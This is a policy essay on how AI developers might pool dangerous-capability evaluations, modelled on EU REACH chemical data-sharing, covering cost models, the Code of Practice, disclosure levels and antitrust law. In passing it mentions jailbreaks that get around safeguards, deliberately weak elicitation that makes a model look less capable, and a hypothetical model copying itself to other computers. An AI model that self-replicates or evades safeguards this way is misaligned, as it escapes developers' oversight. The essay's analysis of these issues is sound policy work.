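| Human baseline or trial | Mostly | Little for a baseline, but a trial may need new participants for each model |
| Secure test setting | Yes | Installation and debugging |
| Drawing out the model's full ability | General methods only | Most of the original work |
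| Model runs | No | The full price for each model |
| Interpretation | Common standards only | Expert judgment on each model |

The threat model describes who might misuse an AI model, what they would try to do and which steps they would find hardest. It is mostly about people, so two developers worried about the same kind of beginner could share one. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, treats such knowledge separately from tests of a model. Under its safety chapter (online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), developers gather "model-independent information" from sources such as scientific literature, expert interviews and records of past incidents. They may also use forecasts made with other developers to estimate when their models will become more dangerous. Experts would have to revisit a shared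 threat model when AI models gained a new kind of ability, such as reading photographs of laboratory equipment.

Tasks and marking schemes are also easy to copy, but marking can be expensive. PaperBench, which tests whether an AI system can reproduce 20 published machine-learning papers, has a marking scheme with 8,316 criteria. Any developer can use the scheme, but according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), marking one system's attempts costs $1,320 in total with a small AI model, or about $830 per paper with a more powerful one.

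A human baseline shows how well people do on the same tasks as a model. Developers can reuse it because people's scores don't depend on which model they are compared with. The conditions have to match, though, and the Frontier Model Forum lists several that affect the result, including how much time people had, whether they could look things up and what they stood to gain from doing well.

Developers could share the software for the secure test setting, an isolated computer system in which a model can, for example, attack practice machines without reaching real ones. The Code mentions shared evaluation methods and infrastructure as a way to improve efficiency. Each developer would still have to make the software work with its own models. Faults in the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs on two benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps.

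Elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, is much harder to share. Testers try different prompts, give the model tools, let it work for longer and sometimes train it further. They also need a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and only the developer can supply that for a closed model. The Code requires testers to draw out at least as much ability as the relevant attackers could, and to give the model at least the kinds of tools that customers are likely to give it. A developer could borrow a competitor's methods but would have to test which of them worked on its own model.

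An outside evaluator that works for several developers faces the same problem. It needs access, technical information and time for each model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get too little of all three. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the Code gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

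Each developer must also pay for its own runs, usually several per task, because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs.

Finally, someone has to decide what the scores mean. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers themselves decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. They could agree on a common standard, such as requiring that beginners using the model perform well below experts, but an expert would still have to judge whether a particular model met it.

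### Why the result stays with the model

Unlike a toxicity study, an AI evaluation describes one version of one model, with particular tools and safeguards. Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of laboratory questions correctly, then 60% after the developer lets it search the web. The first result was accurate, but it does not describe the product customers now use.

The result also depends on how much computing power the testers allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the limit changes both an agent's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. Testers can keep raising the limit until the score levels off, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cautions in a July note on measuring ability that this gives no well-defined answer if the score never levels off.

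A test result can go out of date even if the developer doesn't change the model. After release, users find better prompts and build new tools, which may let the model do things that testers could not get it to do. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving a margin for such improvements or treating results as valid only for a limited time.

Developers can also offer the same model to different customers with different safeguards. Some run trusted access programmes, which place fewer restrictions on approved users such as researchers. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* warns that biological evaluations have largely focused on the standard product and covered these programmes less consistently. Toxicity studies don't have this problem, because a solvent is equally toxic whoever buys it, although exposure may differ.

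GovAI also finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Shared tasks and baselines would make comparison easier, even if they saved no money. If six developers gave their models the same questions under the same conditions, a regulator could at least tell which model had scored highest.

### The Code's rule on similar models

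Under the Code, a developer can avoid part of an evaluation by showing that its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that it or another company has already assessed. The older model, called the safe reference model, must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed a full risk assessment that its developer reported to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. There must also be no other reason to think the older model's risks are unacceptable.

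The new model qualifies for a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons, if it meets three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
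- the developer knows of no other difference, for instance in safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The developer then does not have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the steps it skipped.

This rule matters more now that the AI Office can enforce the obligations behind the Code. It gained that power on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

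REACH has a comparable rule, called read-across. A company may predict a property of an untested substance from studies of a similar one if it can explain why the two should behave alike. For example, if the body quickly turns two solvents into the same breakdown product, a study of one may show what the other does to the liver. The petroleum categories described earlier relied on such similarities.

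Read-across needs a scientific reason, usually based on chemical structure. The Code relies mainly on benchmark scores, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from its design. Read-across can show that a substance is dangerous, whereas the Code's rule can only show that a model is no more dangerous than another. The newest and most capable models, which need the most expensive tests, will usually not qualify because they score higher than any earlier model.

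The Code's rule is also less useful for sharing between competitors. A developer must know enough about the reference model, and the Code assumes it does only if it built the model or has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves). Google would therefore struggle to use a closed Anthropic model as its reference. In chemicals, a company can pay for a competitor's study and use it for read-across, but the Code gives developers no right to buy the equivalent evidence.

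Both rules give companies an incentive to overstate similarity. A chemical group could use a weak read-across argument to avoid paying for a study, and an AI developer could make a new model look no more capable than an old one by putting little effort into elicitation. An easy benchmark would also make the two models look alike if both scored 98%, even if one were much better at harder work. The Code's requirement for up-to-date benchmarks should limit this, but only if harder benchmarks exist.

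### When companies do have the same model

Many companies host or adapt open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Two hosts can check in seconds whether they have the same model by comparing digital fingerprints of their files. Solvent importers had a harder task because they had to compare their products' purity and impurities.

All hosts of the same downloaded model could share one thorough evaluation, much as companies share data in a REACH joint submission. The evaluation should measure what the model can do without safeguards, since anyone with a copy can try to remove them. Each host would then test only what it had changed. A host that had only told the model to answer questions about train times would have little to test, while one that had trained it further on biology papers might need a new evaluation.

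Suppose 20 hosts each had a duty to evaluate the same model, the main evaluation cost $500,000, and checking one host's changes cost $25,000. The hosts would spend $10.5 million in total if they worked separately, but $1 million if they shared the main evaluation. These figures are invented, and hosts do not generally have such a duty today, but this is the closest AI equivalent to 20 importers of acetone.

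The Code already uses open-weight models as a common point of comparison for its security requirements. Developers do not have to meet them for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would presumably gain little from stealing such a model. An open-weight model could also serve several developers as a safe reference model, if its maker published enough about it.

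Results can also be reused when several organisations test the same model. A developer may run a set of benchmarks, then a university reproduces part of the work, an auditor repeats it and a journalist checks a few scores. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that these testers often pay for nearly the same runs because each publishes only a final score. If the first tester also published the model's individual answers and the settings it used, the next could spend its money on something new. The article estimates that using each result from the most expensive benchmarks twice would save more than all the known ways of shortening tests.

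### What pooling could save

For developers with different models, a simple cost model shows when sharing is worthwhile. It is illustrative and does not come from a published study. Let F be the cost of the reusable parts, v the cost of the parts that each developer must do for itself, and n the number of developers. Working separately, they spend n(F + v) in total. If they pay for the reusable parts only once, they spend F + nv. Therefore:

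**Share of the total bill saved = F/(F + v) × (1 − 1/n)**

With six developers, pooling saves 67% if F is four times v, but only 17% if v is four times F. Adding members makes less difference. The European Commission says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of companies, and the experts who led its drafting assumed between five and 15. If F is four times v, going from five members to 15 raises the saving from 64% to 75%.

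The formula leaves out the cost of running the group, which was a large part of the total cost in the chemical disputes that reached ECHA. If six AI developers saved 17% of their original testing costs by cooperating but spent 20% of those costs on meetings and contracts, they would lose money.

### What the parts cost

Building a good test usually costs far more than running it once. One of the organisers of a large biology trial, writing for METR (2026), put the cost of building LAB-Bench at $2.9 million and estimated about $0.4 million for VCT, a set of questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. By comparison, a full PaperBench evaluation costs about $9,500 to run. The most expensive single run listed in April 2026 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that tests AI agents on nine benchmarks, cost $2,829. These run costs are only a rough guide, because the benchmarks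 cover general skills such as coding and web browsing.

Repeating the tests adds to the cost. Running nine models through all nine of the leaderboard's benchmarks once cost about $40,000, and eight runs would cost about $320,000. The cost also depends on how testers set up the agent, and in one comparison it varied by a factor of 33 for the same tasks.

Expert baselines also cost more than model runs. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, has a baseline of 71 attempts by human experts, each limited to eight hours. If every attempt took the full time and the experts charged $150 an hour, the baseline would cost about $85,000. One pass by a model costs $140 to $840 in computing.

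On these figures, AI testing looks much closer to the case where sharing saves 67%. But they leave out the staff who do the elicitation, and developers do not seem to publish what they spend on this. Suppose it takes five people 20 working days, at $1,500 each per day, plus $50,000 of computing. That makes $200,000 for each model. A developer may also release several models before it needs a new test. The table shows how these assumptions change the saving for six developers:

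| Illustrative case | F | v per developer | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, one model, runs only | $400,000 | $10,000 | 81% |
| VCT, one model, with staff | $400,000 | $200,000 | 56% |
| VCT, four models, with staff | $400,000 | $800,000 | 28% |
| LAB-Bench, four models, with staff | $2,900,000 | $800,000 | 65% |

Sharing therefore saves most on tests that are expensive to build. It saves much less on a cheap question set that developers run on many models with a lot of elicitation. The table also assumes that each developer would otherwise build its own test. Developers already commonly use LAB-Bench, so forming a group to build it would save them nothing. The savings would come from private tests that several developers now build separately.

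Trials with human participants are probably the best candidates for sharing. The trial that METR's writer helped organise cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

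METR's writer says most of the costs were fixed and letting participants use another model would be straightforward. The writer also suggests that AI companies could fund such trials jointly. If 80% of the cost were fixed, F would be four times v, and six developers would save 67% by sharing a trial.

But adding a model in this way does not show how much that model helped. If participants can switch between three companies' models, the trial measures what a beginner could do with the AI available at the time. To measure six models separately, the organisers would need a group of participants for each, plus an internet-only group. With about 76 participants per group, as in the Active Site trial, they would need more than 500 people in total.

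Sharing would still help, because one internet-only group could serve as the control for all six models. Six separate trials would need 12 groups, while a joint trial would need seven, and so 42% fewer participants. The developers would also share the laboratory, the task design and the ethics approval. Sharing would be easier with computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of such tasks, using several models.

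A joint trial of AI models in general may be more practical. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running these expensive studies periodically to assess overall risk, then applying the findings to representative models. Developers could keep running cheaper benchmarks on each new model between trials. This would be a form of read-across, in which the trial is the original study and the benchmarks are evidence that a new model is similar enough to those tested.

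### Why shared tests wear out

A toxicity study can stay useful for decades, but an AI test may lose much of its value within a year because its questions leak or models become too good at it. Developers then have to pay F again.

A question set leaks when its answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then give the right answers without having the skill being tested, so it may look more dangerous than it is. Publishing the questions online makes a leak more likely, but private tests can leak too if a developer keeps records of what testers typed. Under the Code, developers agree not to train their models on outside evaluators' test runs without permission.

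Data can also leak through the software around a model, rather than through its training data. In December 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard withdrew one of its set-ups for a customer-service benchmark after its logs revealed a leak of this kind. Testers can hold back some tasks to check whether a system has learned the skill or only the test. An earlier review of 17 agent benchmarks found that seven had no held-back tasks, and five of the other ten had held back tasks too similar to the published ones. It is harder to find out whether dangerous-capability questions have entered training data, because outsiders get little information about that data and often cannot verify what they get.

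The evidence that models outgrow tests is clearer. Developers once used biology benchmarks to help rule out risk, since a model that did worse than experts seemed unlikely to replace them. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to METR's writer, AI now beats experts on most biology benchmarks, and most benchmarks seem to be "beaten" within months. A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, since AI gave beginners in the trial no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks. But developers can no longer use a benchmark to help rule out risk once models outperform experts on it.

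If a set of questions costs $400,000 and lasts six months, a year of questions costs $800,000. Trials also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models appeared while the Active Site trial was running, and METR's writer proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. Two trials a year at $1.9 million each would cost $3.8 million, or about $630,000 for each of six developers. The results for beginners without AI might stay useful longer than those for any model.

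Sharing a test saves much more when models outgrow it than when it leaks. If models outgrow the tests used by six developers, replacing one shared test instead of six separate ones saves 83%. But a shared test leaks if any of the six developers leaks it. If each has a 5% chance of doing so in a year, the chance that the shared test leaks is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If replacing a test costs F, the expected cost of replacing leaked tests is 0.30F a year for six separate tests and 0.26F for the shared one, a saving of only about 12%. A leak of the shared test would also leave all six developers without a reliable test, whereas with separate tests the other five could carry on.

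## What rival developers would have to disclose

Six AI developers could build a biology test together and each keep its score secret. They would save money, but none of them would learn whether another was about to release a dangerous model. Chemical firms rarely had to choose between sharing and secrecy, because they could share the studies they needed for registration and still keep most of their business private.

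### What REACH let firms keep secret

A letter of access usually came without the full study report, so an importer could register a solvent using a liver study it had read only in summary. The study's owner could continue selling access to others and keep the study for uses outside REACH, such as registering the substance in another country.

Some steps required facts that neither side wanted to reveal. To establish that they made the same substance, two producers had to compare impurities, which can show how a company makes its product. ECHA's guidance on data sharing suggests giving such information to a trustee, an independent third party that keeps it confidential. The trustee could tell the producers that their solvents matched without showing either of them the other's analysis. It could also collect sales volumes, split a bill by volume, and tell each company only what it owed.

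Under the regulation, the public normally cannot see exact tonnages, precise uses, the full composition of mixtures or the links between manufacturers and their customers. Companies can ask ECHA to withhold certain other details, including some study summaries, if they explain how publication would harm them. A company could also use the opt-out described earlier for commercially sensitive information.

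Competition law applied in full inside the forums. Two competitors who had to share a rat study were still barred from discussing prices or dividing up customers, and using a trustee made it easier to show that they had not done so.

These protections were usually enough because a hazard study reveals little about the company that paid for it. Test results that hurt sales of REACH & Colours' dye would also have hurt its competitors' sales of the same dye.

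### What an AI result reveals

An AI test result describes one company's product, often before it is on sale. Suppose a developer learns that a competitor's unreleased model completes 70% of a set of hacking tasks, while the best public model completes 45%. The developer now knows it is about to fall behind, probably in ordinary programming as well as hacking. It might respond by releasing its next model early, with less testing. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes this pressure as a collective-action problem, in which each company spends less time on safeguards for fear of falling behind.

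The details of a test can also help attackers. If a developer records which prompts got past its model's safeguards, attackers can use that record to get past them too. The answer key to questions on growing viruses may be dangerous even without a model.

A competitor could also learn from the model's answers. Developers can train a new model on the outputs of another, a method called distillation, and a complete record of a long evaluation contains many answers to difficult problems. The record of one evaluation is probably too small for copying a whole model, but it could still help a competitor improve its own model at the skills tested.

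### Four levels of disclosure

Developers could share test methods without results, or results without the details. The table sorts these options into four levels. The levels and the judgments about them are inferences.

| What developers disclose | What rivals learn | Safety benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Methods only | How others test, and which risks they take seriously | Better tests and more comparable results |
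| Pass or fail against a threshold | Whether a model has crossed a known line | Warning that other models may soon cross it |
| Scores to a neutral body | Little, unless the body publishes or leaks them | Independent comparison, and a check on weak testing |
| Full results to rivals | How capable the model is, and where it is weak | Rivals can check the work and look for the same faults |

Sharing methods would capture nearly all the cost savings described in the previous section, because methods are the reusable parts of an evaluation. It carries some commercial risk. A technique for drawing out a model's hidden biology skills may also make the model better at paid work, and a developer that suddenly proposes a test for whether models copy themselves to other computers may reveal that one of its own models has tried. But these disclosures are small compared with revealing a model's score.

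A pass or fail result also warns other developers. If one developer's model can guide a beginner through a dangerous procedure, others can expect their own models to do so before long and prepare safeguards, even without the exact score. How much rivals learn depends on the number of thresholds. With a single threshold at 50%, they learn only which half of the scale the model is in, while thresholds at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% let them place its score to within 20 percentage points. Reporting a result before release also reveals that a new model exists, so developers could report ordinary results after release and reserve early warnings for the most serious threshold.

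A neutral body could receive the scores, much as a chemical trustee received impurity data. If one developer had spent two days trying to draw out its model's abilities and another had spent 20, the body could notice and ask the first to try harder. This would help with thin files. But the body would need more expertise than a chemical trustee, because it would have to judge the quality of the work as well as compare figures.

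The body would also have to be careful about what it published. Suppose it announced that six models had scored 50% on average. A developer that had scored 40% could work out that the other five averaged 52%, but would learn little about any one of them. If only two developers took part and the average was the same, it could work out that the other had scored exactly 60%. There are so few frontier developers that even an anonymous top score might be easy to trace.

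Sending full results to rivals has the highest commercial cost and adds the least to safety. A neutral body could check the analysis instead, and a competitor needs only a description of a weakness to look for it in its own model. Developers could therefore keep most of the safety benefit by sharing methods and known weaknesses with one another, sending scores to the neutral body, and announcing when a model crosses a serious threshold.

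### What developers share now

Developers already share some weaknesses under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as covering three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and tampering with training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who is behind them and how they work;
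- capabilities of concern, such as abilities related to weapons, cyberattacks and models acting on their own.

Only the last category clearly covers the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum's account of the first year, reports that members successfully shared the covered information. Its specific examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. These all concern weaknesses and defences, so members may have exchanged few or no capability scores.

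The agreement also restricts how recipients can use the information. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they may use it for purposes such as detecting threats, improving safeguards and designing evaluations, but only to make AI safer or more secure. A letter of access in chemicals is similarly limited, usually covering only registration. The chemical limit is easier to enforce because ECHA can see which studies a company cites, while nobody can easily tell whether an engineer who learned a new prompting technique from a competitor later used it to improve a commercial product.

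The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a competitive disadvantage. It therefore recommends that taking part in a sharing forum should not trigger a duty to report to the authorities. Under REACH, by contrast, companies shared studies in order to submit them to a regulator. Keeping regulators out may encourage frankness, but then nobody outside the group can check who contributes. A member could collect every other company's jailbreaks and offer none of its own, and the Forum did not report how much each member had shared in its February and May 2026 accounts.

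The Frontier Model Forum's membership is also narrow. According to Just Security, it does not include SpaceXAI or any start-ups or smaller companies. The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to distribute some safety tools it considers too sensitive to publish.

### Sharing information about model copying

Developers have a commercial reason to work together against distillation, which lets competitors copy their products cheaply. The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) reports that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may not have looked unusual on their own. If the same people also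 had accounts with OpenAI and Google, the three companies could find them faster by comparing network addresses and patterns of use.

In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. But Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, said in testimony quoted by Just Security that members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify it. He said that because of antitrust concerns they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it".

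Rivalry may explain some of this reluctance, as the Just Security article acknowledges. But if fear of antitrust law can stop companies from discussing a common enemy, it could also stop them from discussing their own models' dangerous abilities.

### Embedded assessors as trustees

Outside assessors now work inside two of the leading developers and could perhaps act as trustees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They would check its training process as well as its finished models. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

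OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation publishes independently within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR therefore works inside two direct competitors, which puts it in roughly the same position as a chemical trustee. It could check whether both had run a shared test with equal effort, then publish that conclusion without the scores. It would probably need both companies' consent to combine what it had learned, and each might worry that staff who knew its secrets would accidentally reveal them to the other. Using separate teams would reduce that risk but make comparison harder.

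The publication rules seem compatible with the levels of disclosure above. A company could black out a score and the prompts that produced it but still let the assessor report that the model had crossed a threshold. Delay is a bigger problem, because if an assessor finds that a model is too dangerous to release but postpones its report until after the release, the public gets the warning too late. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that depends on the company for access may find it hard to refuse.

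Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank. Neither METR nor a chemical trustee has such power, but a chemical firm that ignored its trustee's findings still had to satisfy ECHA before it could sell anything. An AI assessor relies mainly on publicity to put pressure on developers, so its right to publish matters more than a chemical trustee's would.

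### Testing together and delaying together

Developers have to comply with antitrust law whether they share information directly or through an assessor. Much of the 2026 debate in the United States mixed up two kinds of cooperation that carry very different legal risks.

Suppose six developers build a test of virology skills together, and each decides for itself what to do with the results. This does not limit anyone's sales. But if they also agree not to release new models for three months, customers lose a choice that competition would have given them, and a court may see an agreement to restrict output. American courts treat some such agreements as illegal per se, which means the companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits.

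Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Just Security warns that public safety is a weak justification even under this test. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. A pause is therefore the hardest agreement to defend. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

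A shared test with an agreed consequence falls in between. If the six developers promise not to release any model that fails their virology test, they have agreed on both a safety standard and a limit to one another's sales. REACH companies never had to make such a promise, because they agreed only on the studies and the law kept unregistered substances off the market. If a law set the threshold for AI models, developers would likewise have to agree only on the test. Without such a law, a voluntary group must either set the consequence itself, at greater legal risk, or leave each member free to ignore a bad result.

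### Amodei's request for government help

Amodei's essay, published on 12 September 2026, called for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. He wrote that some of this would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation, either through a standards body or by granting waivers.

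Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. OpenAI saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Lehane cited the airline industry as an example of competitors helping one another with safety. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because Lehane was talking about safety work in general, while Amodei also wanted to limit how fast companies develop their models.

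### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill on 23 July to protect some cooperation from antitrust claims. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a companion bill the same day.

The text of U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists the risks that companies could work on together. They include theft or distillation by certain foreign countries, help with weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. The bill then treats the two kinds of cooperation separately:

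| | Sharing information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Information, software, data and staff for work such as testing and evaluation | Limits on developing, training, testing, using or releasing AI |
| Notice to the Justice Department | Not required | Required in advance, in writing |
| Purpose | Only to address a listed risk | Only to reduce a listed risk |

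Both kinds would be affirmative defences, so a company facing a lawsuit would have to prove it had acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose. Companies receiving information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if the cooperation was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

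Companies would be notifying the Justice Department of a delay, not requesting approval. The department would have to keep the notice from the public, so customers might never learn why several companies had postponed their models at once. Senator Adam Schiff's office says companies would have to give notice before any coordinated action, but the bill's text requires it only for delays and limits.

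A joint test of whether models can help make a biological weapon would fit easily under the first column. Splitting the cost might be harder, because the bill's protection for sharing does not permit "exchanges of price or cost information". Its drafters probably had the price of AI products in mind, but the words could also cover an itemised breakdown of a test's costs, which REACH requires companies to give one another. Sharing that breakdown would not automatically be illegal, but the exemption might not cover it. Developers could reduce the risk by having a trustee collect each member's costs and send out only the amounts due.

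The bill would also protect agreements to limit testing and evaluation if their only purpose was to reduce a listed risk. Developers could have good reasons for such a limit, for example to keep a dangerous hacking test off computers connected to the internet. But they might also use this protection to defend skipping an expensive test. They would then have to prove that saving money had played no more than an insubstantial part in the decision.

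Each version went to its chamber's judiciary committee on the day it was introduced. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* and FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* list no later action. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in September that the proposal had also become part of the annual defence bill, as Claims Journal reported. Two days later, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, wrote that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Neither report establishes whether the final law will include the exemption.

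### Whether existing law is enough

The strongest argument for new legislation is that company lawyers are cautious. Members of the Law Reform Institute, who advised the bill's sponsors on its text, made this argument in detail in Just Security. They point out that the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, which left companies with less to rely on. A company can ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an opinion on a particular plan, but the answer often takes months.

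They also cite a precedent from cybersecurity. In April 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, partly because a statement by federal agencies does not bind private plaintiffs or state authorities. Congress passed a specific exemption 20 months later.

Others think the law already leaves enough room for joint safety work. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can do more of it than the debate over a waiver suggests. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One said guidance would be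 easier to amend or withdraw than a law if technology changed. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has asked the agencies for clearer guidance on standards and safety testing.

Developers seem to have little reason to wait for Congress before running a shared test, as opposed to agreeing on a shared delay. A trial with human participants may take more than a year, so developers could request a legal opinion before they start, whereas a researcher who has just discovered a serious jailbreak cannot wait three months for one. Developers could also use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which reduces the antitrust risk for joint research ventures that notify the government. Just Security describes this law as generally unsuitable for AI security because urgent cooperation often has no formal contract, but a group formed to build and pay for a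 test would almost certainly have one.

### Critics of an exemption

Opponents of an antitrust exemption suspect the largest developers want protection from competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by another name", Yildirim reports. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for both regulation and an exemption, since the regulation could keep new competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismiss the request as a ruse. The Trump administration has called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

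Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic leads the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreement that froze everyone's position would suit the leader, though this doesn't show that Amodei is insincere. Gomez has a commercial interest too, since strict standards could cost Cohere more than its larger competitors. These interests give courts and regulators a reason to look at what an agreement does as well as what its members say it is for.

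Most of this criticism is about slowing development or controlling who may enter the market. It applies less strongly to sharing test methods, but it still applies. If the six largest developers designed an expensive test and regulators or customers came to expect every company to pass it, a start-up might not be able to afford the test. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

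REACH partly protects companies that join late by requiring fair, transparent and non-discriminatory data-sharing terms. An AI testing group could similarly license its test to any developer for a share of the actual cost, with smaller companies paying only for the parts they need. A start-up that joined late would still have had no say in what the test measured. The group could reduce the founding members' advantage by giving smaller developers and outside experts a vote on the design, but each extra person who sees the questions makes a leak more likely.

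## Whether AI developers would join and pay

Antitrust law probably allows developers to build a shared test, but it doesn't require them to pay for one. Frontier developers have joined several voluntary safety arrangements since 2023. A test suite that costs millions of dollars and soon needs replacing is a bigger commitment, and each company might hope that the others would build it without its money.

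### Who tests and pays now

Developers pay for most dangerous-capability testing because their own staff do most of it. Governments fund Britain's AISI and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test certain models before release. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also run tests, some as the embedded assessors described in the previous section. Their money may come from donors, a government or the developer whose model they test, but that developer's rivals do not normally contribute.

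The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest case of rivals funding work together. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that the forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations in nearly three years (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Even if its six members had supplied $10 million in equal shares, each would have paid about $1.7 million over the whole period, less than the $1.9 million cost of the single biology trial described earlier.

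Several important developers are outside the Forum, including SpaceX (which makes the Grok models), Nvidia, and smaller companies such as Cohere and Mistral. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have powerful open-weight models, are outside it too. These companies may still test their models, and SpaceX and Nvidia have signed the White House agreement discussed below, but the Forum's sharing agreement does not bind any of these companies. DeepSeek would also be an awkward partner because, as Meserole notes, it faces accusations of distilling American models.

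### What free-riding would look like

A developer can free-ride by skipping a test and relying on someone else's result. Suppose Anthropic spends six weeks testing a model for biological risks and then releases it. A smaller company finishes a model that scores slightly lower on public benchmarks and decides that if Anthropic's model was safe enough, its own must be too. The company may be right, but nobody has tried hard to find out what its model can do, and the model's safeguards may be weaker than Anthropic's.

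A developer can also join a group, use the other members' best work and contribute little. Outsiders could not easily detect this under the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, as the previous section noted.

It is harder to object when a developer uses a published test it did not help fund. Another company downloading LAB-Bench costs the test's makers nothing, and the public benefits if that company tests its model. The problem comes when a test stops being useful and everyone waits for someone else to fund the next one. Public cybersecurity tests have nearly reached this point. Meserole testified that many models now score so highly on them that the results no longer meaningfully indicate progress. Anthropic's Mythos model had completed every task in CyBench, a widely used cybersecurity test.

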